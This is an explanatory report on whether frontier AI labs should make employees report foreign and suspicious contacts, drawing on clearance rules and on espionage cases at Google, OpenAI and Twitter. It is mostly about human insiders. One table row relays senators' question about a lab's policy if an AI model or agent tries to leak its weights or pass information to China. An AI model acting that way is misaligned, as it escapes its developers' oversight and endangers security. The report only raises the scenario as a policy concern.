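# Whether Frontier AI Labs Should Require Employees to Report Foreign and Suspicious Contacts

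## What contact reporting is and why AI labs are being asked for it

In contact reporting, people in sensitive jobs tell a security office about certain dealings with outsiders, chiefly foreign nationals and anyone who seems to be seeking secrets. In the United States, it applies mostly to people with security clearances, which are government permissions to see classified information. For example, clearance holders must report starting a romance with a foreign citizen or being pressed by a stranger at a conference for details of a classified project.

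The companies that build the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few others), now hold secrets that foreign governments want. Most of their employees have no security clearance, which raises the question of whether labs should adopt a contact-reporting duty similar to the one for clearance holders. Under such a duty, staff must tell their employer about specified outside contacts or face discipline.

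Pressure on the labs to do more about their own staff has grown since October 2026, when federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on a charge of hiding a recording device in a conference room. Earlier public proposals concern vetting more than reporting. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that risk-based checks on personnel would let US labs keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization RAND, suggests among other options that the government give AI developers more access to its vetting programs.

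Vetting mostly looks at people before they start the job, while contact reporting covers the time after. An insider is someone with authorized access who misuses it, whether recruited by others or acting alone. According to Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, most known insiders turned harmful only after they had joined, and the most dangerous are recruited and directed by a capable outside power, such as a hostile state. Vetting at hiring misses a recruitment that happens three years later, but a report of the first approach might catch it. Martin and Mercer also warn that many personnel security practices rest on limited evidence, and contact reporting is one of the older practices.

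### Three kinds of report

People use the phrase "contact reporting" for three different things, and a good deal of the argument about it comes from mixing them up.

One kind of contact report covers an employee's own foreign ties, such as a partner, a close friend, or a bank account abroad. The tie is reportable even if nothing has gone wrong, because the other person is foreign or has a link to a named country. This makes it a nationality trigger.

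Another is an employee's report of a suspicious approach, meaning an outside contact that seems aimed at obtaining secrets, access or cooperation, whatever the person's nationality. The contact is reportable because of what somebody asked, offered or agreed to, so the rule has a conduct trigger. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at defense contractors, gives everyday examples in a leaflet for their staff (DCSA, 2021). They include a business contact who wants information outside the scope of the contract, an acquaintance who is curious about coworkers or job duties, and anyone who asks an employee to break company policy.

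The last kind of report is one a company makes to the government. The employee does not write it and may never hear of it. It can be based on something an employee reported or something the company found in its access logs.

"Contact reporting" can refer to three different practices, and employees may accept some but not others. An engineer may be willing to tell the security team that a "consultant" offered money for details of a training run, but refuse to hand over a list of relatives in Shanghai. A colleague may accept both and object only when the company forwards the file to the FBI. A lab that announces "contact reporting" without saying which practice it means will get objections to all three.

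### How the clearance system does it

The central text is *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (SEAD 3), which took effect in June 2017. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), whose head sets clearance policy for the executive branch. The directive applies to officials, contractors and consultants who have access to classified information or hold a government post that an agency has designated as sensitive.

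All of them must report unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service. They must also report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, obligation or intimacy, and any contact with a foreign national that involves exchanging personal information. Limited or casual public contact, such as chatting to a foreign tourist on a train, is exempt. After the first report, they need to give an update only when the relationship changes significantly. They normally need advance approval for private foreign travel.

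Some further duties depend on the level of access. Holders of Secret and Top Secret clearances must report attempts to get protected information from them through elicitation (drawing it out in seemingly innocent talk), blackmail, coercion or enticement. Top Secret holders must also report foreign property, foreign bank accounts, voting in a foreign election, and a foreign roommate who stays more than 30 days. Everyone covered by the rules must report certain concerns about other covered people, including unexplained wealth, alcohol abuse and unwillingness to follow security rules. A lab can copy the rules on contacts without this duty to report on other people, which goes well beyond contacts.

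The directive's appendix lists different details for the first two kinds of report. For a continuing relationship, ODNI asks for the foreign national's name, citizenship and occupation, the nature of the relationship, and how long and how often the two have been in touch. For an attempted elicitation, it asks for the date, the names, the method of contact and the type of information sought, but not citizenship.

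A 2020 rule extended the directive's reporting duties to all contractor personnel with clearances (Federal Register, 2020). eCFR's *Reporting requirements* sets out the current procedure. An employee tells the company's facility security officer. The company then reports suspicious contacts to the government agency that supervises its security, and writes to the nearest FBI field office about actual, probable or possible espionage. The regulation covers efforts by any individual, "regardless of nationality", to obtain classified information or to elicit information from a cleared employee. It also bars contractors from filing reports based on rumor, and notes that courts have protected contractors from defamation claims over reports that the government requires. A lab that voluntarily reported an uncleared employee could not point to such a requirement in its defense.

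This system covers over a million cleared employees at 12,000 facilities, according to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*. DCSA concedes there that the thousands of individual travel reports were a challenge for contractors and their security staff. FISWG, a working group of industrial security officers in Florida, cites "many thousands" of suspicious contact reports a year. A reporting duty can therefore operate at a large scale, though routine reports of foreign ties and travel create a lot of paperwork. The figures don't show how many reports led to a spy.

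### Why most lab employees fall outside it

A lab's secrets are valuable, but most are not classified. Department of Defense guidance to industry limits SEAD 3's "covered individuals" to contractor personnel who have a clearance or are in the process of getting one. A lab may well have a small cleared team doing classified work for the government, and its members must report under SEAD 3, but colleagues who have never applied for a clearance have no such duty. Many of them could not easily get a clearance, since the government generally reserves clearances for US citizens and the labs employ many foreign nationals.

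These employees can access roughly three kinds of information. The first is model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. The second is algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better. The third is plans, such as release dates, deals, and who will meet whom.

The distinction matters for contact reporting because weights are files that a company can protect by encrypting them, restricting access and logging every copy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the large developers, recommends such measures in its *Issue Brief*, including controls that require two or more administrators to act together. These measures don't stop an engineer from explaining an algorithmic secret, such as a training method, from memory over dinner. A report of the dinner invitation would be most useful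 against this kind of loss.

The number of people who hold such secrets depends on how a lab runs its internal systems. For a November 2026 story, published in The Indian Express as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, Reuters interviewed five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, because most of the code was in one shared repository. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights or critical details of its models. By OpenAI's own account, an intruder in 2023 got into Slack channels open to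 the whole company, and Reuters reported that the intruder took details about GPT-4. The sources are anonymous and some of their complaints concern the past, but if they are broadly right, far more people at a lab have been worth approaching than the few who can access the weights.

### What the labs do now

The fullest account of what labs tell their staff is a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, which Mint republished. OpenAI's training sessions describe a spy who regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground, befriends an OpenAI parent and slips questions about work into the small talk. Trainers warn that outsiders may offer money, listen in cafes or attempt seduction. In one story, a foreign service sent a blond woman with Champagne to a US diplomat's hotel room in Russia, then a redheaded woman, then a young man. OpenAI also tells staff to leave clothing with the company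 logo at the office, use privacy screens on public transit, and wipe whiteboards in case cleaning staff are compromised. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. According to *頂尖AI公司防間諜 要求員工別做「這些事」*, World Journal's Chinese-language summary of a New York Post story, Anthropic has almost entirely banned items with its logo and reminds people to hide their badges outside the office.

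Besides training staff, AI labs restrict access to their offices and projects and monitor employees. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own employees, and says that it runs strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Some of these measures predate the recent scare. OpenAI had limited who could see or discuss sensitive projects by July 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats*. The companies clearly expect their staff to be targets. Anthropic told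 investors in the filing for its share sale that outsiders could pressure employees to share sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

All of this falls short of a contact-reporting duty, which would specify whom an employee must inform, by when, and what happens if they don't. The Journal describes warnings and frequent reminders to be careful, but no obligation to report. OpenAI may also ask for reports in the same sessions without anyone having mentioned it to a journalist.

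The published documents do not fill the gap on contact reporting. The insider-threat section of the Frontier Model Forum's brief recommends minimal access, monitoring of user behavior, labeling of sensitive data and awareness training, but omits contact reports. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* points to a framework for protecting model weights and responding to safety incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers containing, testing and monitoring models. That month OpenAI also announced a new round of security work, in which an outside firm will use OpenAI's models to probe the company's defenses.

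No public contact-reporting duty has turned up at any frontier lab, though one may exist in an unpublished policy. Such a clause would normally be part of a code of conduct or a conflict-of-interest policy, and the labs have these. For example, a job advertisement for Anthropic's compliance team mentions a Code of Conduct and work on conflicts of interest, outside business activities and "speak-up matters". An employee who must disclose a paid advisory role with a foreign company is already doing something close to reporting a foreign tie.

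### The decisions a lab has to make

A lab considering a contact-reporting rule should start with the problem the rule is meant to solve. The rule might have helped if past insiders hid contacts that an honest colleague would have reported. If they stole files and had no outside contact until the end, it would have done little, and the money would be better spent on access controls.

The lab must also choose its covered roles, the jobs to which the duty applies because of the access they give. A rule limited to these roles can bind far fewer people than a rule for every employee. Labs that handle export-controlled technology may already have made part of this choice in a technology control plan, a company's written procedures for deciding who may access such technology and on what conditions.

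The next choice is whether a contact's nationality or conduct triggers a report, and most of the later problems depend on it. The definition of "foreign" also varies. US export law excludes citizens, permanent residents, and protected refugees and asylees from its definition of a foreign person, whereas SEAD 3 counts permanent residents as foreign nationals.

The lab's lawyers need a draft of the rule before they can check it against discrimination, labor and privacy law, and against the law of each European country where the lab has staff. They also have to make sure the rule allows protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation. A rule that made employees declare every conversation with a journalist or regulator would not meet this requirement.

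The lab also needs a way to enforce the duty. The government can withdraw a clearance and prosecute false statements. A private employer in the United States must rely mostly on dismissal. Employment there is at will by default, which means either side may end a job at any time for any reason that is not unlawful. Dismissal is a serious threat to an honest employee who forgets a form, but it may matter little to someone a foreign state is already paying.

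The decision depends on estimates of how many real approaches to employees the rule would reveal, given that the worst offenders will not report themselves, and how many good researchers would turn down the job or stop talking to colleagues abroad because of it. The lab can then decide whether to require reporting or to ask for it, make it easy and thank the people who do it.

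## The public dispute over spying warnings and foreign staff

The case for a contact-reporting duty depends partly on how often foreign states try to recruit lab employees. Since 2024, former staff, consultants, senators and officials have made strong public claims about this. Court verdicts or official documents support some of these claims. Others are inferences from how Chinese intelligence behaves elsewhere, and a few rely on a single person's account. Most of the accompanying proposals concern hiring, such as tougher vetting or hiring fewer Chinese nationals, and hardly any concern reporting.

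### A warning inside OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that year that he had written an internal memo in 2023 calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

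By his account, leadership was very unhappy about this. Human resources gave him an official warning for going to the board, and someone in that department told him that it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). He concedes that he may not have been as diplomatic as he could have been. When OpenAI fired him months later, he said, it told him that he would have received only another warning if not for the memo.

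OpenAI told employees that it had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. Woo and Palazzolo, of the technology site The Information, first reported this, citing one unnamed person, and did not know what he was said to have leaked. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

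OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment for its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. According to The Independent, OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois later told The New York Times that the employee's security concerns "did not lead to his separation". CryptoSlate also quotes her disputing his description of the incident, which she said OpenAI had "addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company".

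The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Bourgeois was answering questions about the break-in to OpenAI's internal messaging, which The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) dates to early 2023. If OpenAI had dealt with the break-in before Aschenbrenner joined, the break-in cannot have happened a few weeks after he wrote a memo as an employee. Either the two sides mean different incidents or one has the order wrong. The break-in is also weak evidence of foreign spying, since the hacker had no suspected tie to a foreign government, according to Fortune (2024), and OpenAI did not alert the FBI.

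Both sides agree that Aschenbrenner raised security concerns and that OpenAI fired him, but they disagree about why it did so. He is the only source for the remark about racism. If his account of it is right, staff who have seen a colleague warned for talking about Chinese espionage will hesitate to report an approach from a Chinese acquaintance. His memo, though, was about weak defenses, not about an approach to him or anyone else.

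Other employees have described similar responses from management to security complaints. The five sources for the November 2026 Reuters story in The Indian Express said that staff had taken such concerns to top leaders and the board, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. One of the five sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. OpenAI's training sessions now warn staff about spies, so the subject is not awkward to raise there.

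### The April 2025 report

In April 2026, Republican Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage and cited "an April 2025 report" without naming it. They almost certainly meant *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI. The date fits, and the senators' wording is nearly identical to the report's claim that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese "as a matter of highest-level national policy" (Harris and Harris, 2025). The State Department commissioned a different Gladstone report, published in March 2024.

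Harris and Harris, drawing on intelligence professionals who have countered the pressure, say it typically begins with small punishments for relatives in China, such as limits on their healthcare or careers. It can escalate to seizing assets, imprisoning relatives and intimidating the target on US soil. They say Beijing also does this to some US citizens of Chinese origin, particularly those with family or money on the mainland. Several former defense and intelligence officers told them that the ministry selects targets by ethnicity more than by nationality, although public sources have tended to stress nationality.

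The pair interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, including intelligence professionals and lab researchers. They name few of them and have redacted parts of the text, so outsiders can check little of it. One of their main illustrations is a third-hand story about students rather than lab staff, which came from an unnamed former national security executive. The executive said that during a power outage in the Oakland area, a dorm adviser at Berkeley told counterintelligence staff that Chinese students were panicking because they would miss a compulsory check-in. The executive suggested that if a student missed one, a parent's medicine might not arrive.

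Their boldest claim is that all the US frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". It relies mainly on a former defense official's assessment and on insiders' accounts of poor security. They also advise Americans to "assume" that China knows every algorithmic secret the labs have. This assumption may be sensible for planning, but it is not a finding, and they admit they have no specific information about which Chinese companies received the secrets. They were more careful a year earlier, when they said theft attempts were likely to succeed "if they have not already" (quoted in Perrigo (2024), *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*).

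Harris and Harris cite public cases, including the former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets. An unnamed former intelligence official also told them of non-public cases in which China obtained unpublished Google research. But their chapter on personnel contains no example, even an anonymous one, of a frontier lab employee who gave in to threats against relatives. It is reasonable to infer that Beijing has such leverage over some lab employees, but the claim that it has used this leverage at a particular lab is an assertion.

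For a government-backed project, they recommend detailed questions about family and travel, monitoring of communications, reviews of personal phones, and a better clearance process. They do not mention a duty to report contacts, but two of their claims are relevant to such a duty. The first is that, according to lab researchers they spoke to, some algorithmic insights could make training ten times more efficient, and an expert could pass one on in a ten-minute conversation that no access log would record. The second concerns pressure through relatives, which usually involves a message that an employee could report. A conduct trigger would cover that message whether the employee was a Chinese or an American citizen. Employees who are afraid for their parents may still keep quiet, especially if they expect the company to take away their access.

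### Nine questions to nine companies

The senators sent letters to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. The standard text, which appears in Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), sets a deadline of May 26, but Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* gives the deadline as May 20. Apart from the conviction of the former Google employee and the related indictment, most of the evidence in the letter comes from the April 2025 report, so the letter does not independently support those claims.

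| Question | What the senators want to know | Bearing on contact reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the company vets staff, detects insider threats and monitors roles with privileged access | A company with a reporting duty could describe it here |
| 2 | Which insider weaknesses the labs share, and which remedies matter most | A company could argue for or against a duty |
| 3 | Whether it can protect weights and other sensitive insights from Chinese actors, and what it would need to do so | Slight, except for secrets that people carry in their heads |
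| 4 | How many people have privileged access to weights or closely related assets, and how that has changed | Would help to count covered roles |
| 5 | How many Chinese nationals it employs, how many have that access, and how that has changed | None: hiring and access |
| 6 | Which roles it closes to Chinese nationals, and how it screens and monitors people in the most sensitive ones | Slight: mostly hiring and access |
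| 7 | Its policy for notifying the government if it suspects a foreign-linked actor reached or copied sensitive information | Covers company reports to the government |
| 8 | Its policy for notifying the government if an AI model or agent tries to leak weights or pass information to China | None |
| 9 | What help it wants from Congress or the government | Could include advice on foreign approaches |

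The senators never ask whether employees must report a suspicious approach. Their seventh question covers reports to the government, but only once a company suspects that someone has accessed or copied something. If a stranger offers an engineer money and the engineer refuses, nothing has leaked, so a company could answer the question in full without mentioning the offer.

The count of Chinese nationals is also a poor measure of the risk raised in the report the senators relied on. Harris and Harris worry about people whom Beijing can pressure through family or property. Counting Chinese nationals leaves out the American citizens in that position and includes Chinese nationals who have no such ties. It would also have left out Alfozan, the arrested OpenAI engineer, who is Saudi.

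The answers to questions four and five would be new information in any case. Khawam and Schnabel noted after the deadline that company-level figures on foreign AI talent were still not public.

### The order that locked out Anthropic's foreign staff

The Pentagon also made a statement in court about Anthropic's staff in March 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told Anthropic that it needed a license to release two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including inside the United States. According to Khawam and Schnabel, Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign-person employees' access to them. The department lifted the controls on those two models on June 30 after negotiations, but it could impose the same controls on another lab's model.

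The order relied on an old principle of export law, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign person in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule depends entirely on legal status, so a French researcher on a work visa would have lost access along with a Chinese one, while permanent residents would have kept it. Alfozan held a green card, according to Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores sobre la contratación* (2026), so an order of this kind aimed at OpenAI would not have affected him.

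The letter shows that the US government can shut foreign staff out of their own company's models overnight. It is not evidence that any of them spied, and Khawam and Schnabel report no accusation against an Anthropic employee. They also cite a report in The Information that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models, but industry opposition kept the idea out of a June executive order. By contrast, a presidential memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic letter listed personnel vetting among the ways agencies could help AI companies.

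Khawam and Schnabel want agencies to judge people by their contacts and conduct in most cases, instead of excluding foreigners as a group. If the government took that advice, a lab would need some record of those contacts, and a reporting duty is one way to get it. Foreign employees might then accept such a duty as a condition of keeping their jobs, though some could reasonably resent a condition that their American colleagues do not face.

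### Jacob Coxon's "90%"

Jacob Coxon, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that both companies were racing toward dangerous AI. Soon afterwards he told the podcaster Patrick Bet-David that China already had spies in both labs. Asked how sure he was, he said "90%", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*.

Coxon gave no evidence for his claim that China had planted spies at the two companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim very irresponsible, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in World Journal's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*. Coxon had spent three years training models at the two companies, so he knew the workplaces well, but nothing in his published account suggests that he saw a counterintelligence investigation.

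The former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher was more careful than the headlines suggested. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro* (2026) gives a fuller account, in which he accuses no individual, rejects a witch hunt and objects to stereotyping Chinese people. He says he is no expert in security procedures. NDTV reports that he advocates mandatory background checks and perhaps hiring restrictions like those in aerospace. In Infobae's account, he instead predicts a ban on Chinese citizens, which he finds a little sad because they are his friends. He also says the labs do not run background checks on employees, but Anthropic says its vetting is strict.

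Coxon mentions that people inside the labs sometimes joke about the spies. Harris and Harris quote a similar joke from a researcher they spoke to before March 2024, who said colleagues called their company "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies were probably taking everything. Lab employees have evidently suspected spying for years, but a widely shared suspicion can come from a few rumors, so Coxon's 90% and Gladstone's "almost certainly" may not be independent estimates.

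Coxon could still be right. These large companies have secrets that a rich state would want, and a jury has already convicted one Google engineer. But even if he is right, a lab could not decide from his claim whether to adopt contact reporting, because he does not say whether the spies were already working for China when they applied. If China recruited them later, it may also have approached colleagues who refused. A lab would want those colleagues to report the contact, but the remedies Coxon mentions all concern hiring.

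### Citizens only, or faster citizenship

After Alfozan's arrest on October 13, Shaun Maguire, a venture capitalist at Sequoia Capital, and Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, again argued for hiring American citizens, according to the earlier Infobae story, a Spanish version of a Washington Post article. Maguire wrote that Silicon Valley had been extremely open and extremely naive about foreign espionage. The posts described in the article contained no new evidence of spying.

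The same article contrasts them with Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team. She had spoken at an event on Capitol Hill in April, so she was not replying to them or defending OpenAI over the arrest. She called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" (World Journal's *OpenAI工程師裝竊聽器 曝美科技公司僱到間諜的風險* gives the phrase in English) and wanted a fast track to citizenship for them. In support, she estimated that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American. Her argument is about what the country would lose without these people and doesn't address whether some of them are spying. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in being able to hire foreign staff.

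The arrest gives limited support to either side. Prosecutors charged Alfozan under a federal recording statute, and his lawyer points out that they have not accused him of stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited the case while warning about espionage but did not call it state-sponsored, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Mint also quotes Randy Watt, whose firm sells threat assessments to companies, as saying that one arrest means "half a dozen" others are out there, but he gives no basis for the number.

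A citizens-only policy would have kept Alfozan out of OpenAI, which is a point in its favor. It would also have kept out every other noncitizen, while still letting in Americans whom a foreign service had bribed or threatened. Faster citizenship has a similar gap, because the Chinese government could still pressure a newly naturalized engineer whose parents live in Shanghai.

Maguire, Luckey and Mulligan are arguing about who should be hired, whereas a contact-reporting duty would apply to staff after they are hired. One allegation in the Alfozan case does concern contacts. According to The Indian Express, he was in regular touch with a Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia.

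## What employees hid in past cases at technology firms

In the best-documented cases at technology firms, the employee was hiding a second job, a future job or a payment. The employer often already had a rule against this. A duty to report contacts would have helped only if it required an earlier report than the existing rule did, or covered a relationship that the rule missed.

### Linwei Ding and two Chinese startups

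Linwei Ding joined Google as an engineer in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) quotes his employment agreement, which barred any other job or business that "directly relates" to what Google does or plans to do, so he could not work for a Chinese AI company without breaking it. Google also told staff to report remote work from abroad, and automatically limited network access for employees traveling to China, North Korea or Iran.

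Ding did not tell Google about his involvement with two other companies. In June 2022, the chief executive of Rongshu, an early-stage company in Beijing, sent him emails showing that it had offered him the post of chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent the following winter in China and joined meetings with Rongshu's investors. By the end of May 2023, he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for large computing clusters.

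What a report could have prevented depends on when Ding received the offer. According to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*, published just after the first indictment in March 2024, Ding began stealing in 2021, soon after the offer. According to the later indictment, he first uploaded confidential files on May 21, 2022, and the first emails about the job came on June 13. The talks may have started before then, but if Ding had reported the offer when the emails arrived, Google could have checked his account about three weeks after the uploads began and more than ten months before they ended.

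Google first noticed Ding uploading files in December 2023, while he was in China. He told an investigator that he had uploaded them as evidence of his own work and had no intention of leaving. He then signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention his earlier uploads or either company. Less than a week later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

On December 29 Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing five weeks earlier. The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, reports that Google's security staff had received a tip. Investigators then searched his network history and found that he had uploaded more than 1,000 files in 2022 and 2023.

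Of these cases, Ding's offers the best evidence that information about outside ties is worth collecting. Learning about his hidden company led Google to the main theft, whereas an earlier alert about files had led only to an interview and a signed promise. But Google did not learn about the company from Ding, who had not mentioned it when an investigator interviewed him three weeks earlier.

Another employee could have reported Ding sooner. On three days that December, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office entrance to make it look as if he was at work. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* describes the colleague as an intern. A contact-reporting duty wouldn't have covered Ding's request, because it came from inside the company. The clearance system's separate duty to report concerns about coworkers might have covered it, though an intern may find it hard to report a senior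 engineer.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which is theft meant to benefit a foreign government, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft counts stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

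Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

If Google had asked staff to report only contacts with foreign governments, Ding might have had nothing to declare until December 2023, when he prepared an application to a state-sponsored talent program in Shanghai. By then he had finished the main series of uploads. His earlier contacts were a startup's chief executive and private investors, the kind of people many Silicon Valley engineers meet without doing anything wrong.

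### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the invitation to Riyadh

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and the case against him is narrower than much of the coverage suggests. The first charge rested only on a federal recording statute. The October 27 indictment likewise accuses him of intercepting oral communications, not of trade secret theft or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. There were no reports of further charges by late November.

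OpenAI hired Alfozan in July 2025 on a salary of $385,000 a year, with a $2.2 million equity grant. According to the court filing described in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, he exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him. Alfozan agreed to join the royal's AI venture but said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested.

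Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal*, relaying CNBC, notes that the October filing does not specify whether the royal told the suspect to record anything. The filing doesn't name the royal either. If the messages ran throughout 2025, some of them predate his job at OpenAI, and a question about foreign ties when he was hired could have covered them.

Many of his other Saudi ties were public. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* reported that he was listed as a venture partner at RAED Ventures, a Riyadh investment firm. He had talked on an Arabic-language podcast about eventually returning to Saudi Arabia and about forming a group of Saudi professionals in the Bay Area to advise companies back home. Anyone at OpenAI could have learned much of this from a web search.

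Alfozan's contacts with the Saudi government are more awkward, because OpenAI was dealing with the same government. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting, says the Saudi communications minister attended a roundtable Alfozan hosted in September. Prosecutors say he was in touch with the minister and other ministry officials in August and September, and that he repeatedly asked an internal OpenAI tool about the company's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund.

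OpenAI has not published the disclosure rules that applied to him or said whether he told the company about RAED, the roundtable or the invitation to move, so it isn't clear that he hid any of these ties from his employer. Prosecutors do say he hid the recording.

None of what the employees hid came to light through a report about a contact. Antena 3 reports that a routine check uncovered the recorder in an executive conference room. The Singapore broadcaster CNA reports that OpenAI said it used its own AI models to identify the person responsible.

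In the week before the November 24 bail hearing of Alfozan, a Saudi engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room, prosecutors conceded that they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, trade secret theft or work as a foreign agent. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, an Agence France-Presse story that draws on The New York Times, reports the concession. His lawyers cited a similar admission when they asked the court to release him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting.

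Prosecutors opposed the request in a filing the day before the hearing. They described hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations at OpenAI. They also said he had communicated often with people affiliated with the Saudi government, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. They objected that the defense was treating the investigation as complete. His lawyers deny that he has covert ties to that government and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse motive.

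At the hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade secret material on Alfozan's computer, according to The Times of Israel. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse still allowed his release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" before the court. The trial is due to begin on January 20, but the defense plans to ask for a delay.

A duty to report continuing contact with foreign officials would have covered Alfozan's contact with the royal and the minister. With that report, OpenAI could have kept him away from anything to do with its Saudi deals or watched his searches more closely. But an innocent engineer with the same friends and the same plan to go home would have filed an identical report. If the allegations are true, the recording and the searches would have distinguished Alfozan from that engineer, and OpenAI could best have detected those in its own systems and offices.

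### A watch and money at Twitter

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, so dealing with prominent Saudis was part of his job. In August 2022 a federal jury convicted him of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent* describes how he took bribes to look up Twitter users' private information and pass it on for the kingdom and its royal family. According to evidence at trial, the bribes began in December 2014, when a Saudi official gave him a luxury watch in London. The official later sent money to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father.

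The jury found Ahmad Abouammo guilty of money laundering and falsifying records but acquitted him on five wire fraud counts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. He appealed.

A rule requiring employees to report contacts by nationality would have helped little in Abouammo's case. He could have truthfully reported every Saudi he dealt with, and the list would have looked like any partnership manager's contacts. This official differed from the others because he gave Abouammo gifts, which a rule based on contacts' conduct would have covered. Twitter's existing rules also covered them, and Abouammo's lawyers conceded at trial that he had broken those rules by not telling the company what he had received. A second rule requiring the same disclosure would probably have worked no better, since he went on to falsify records in a federal investigation.

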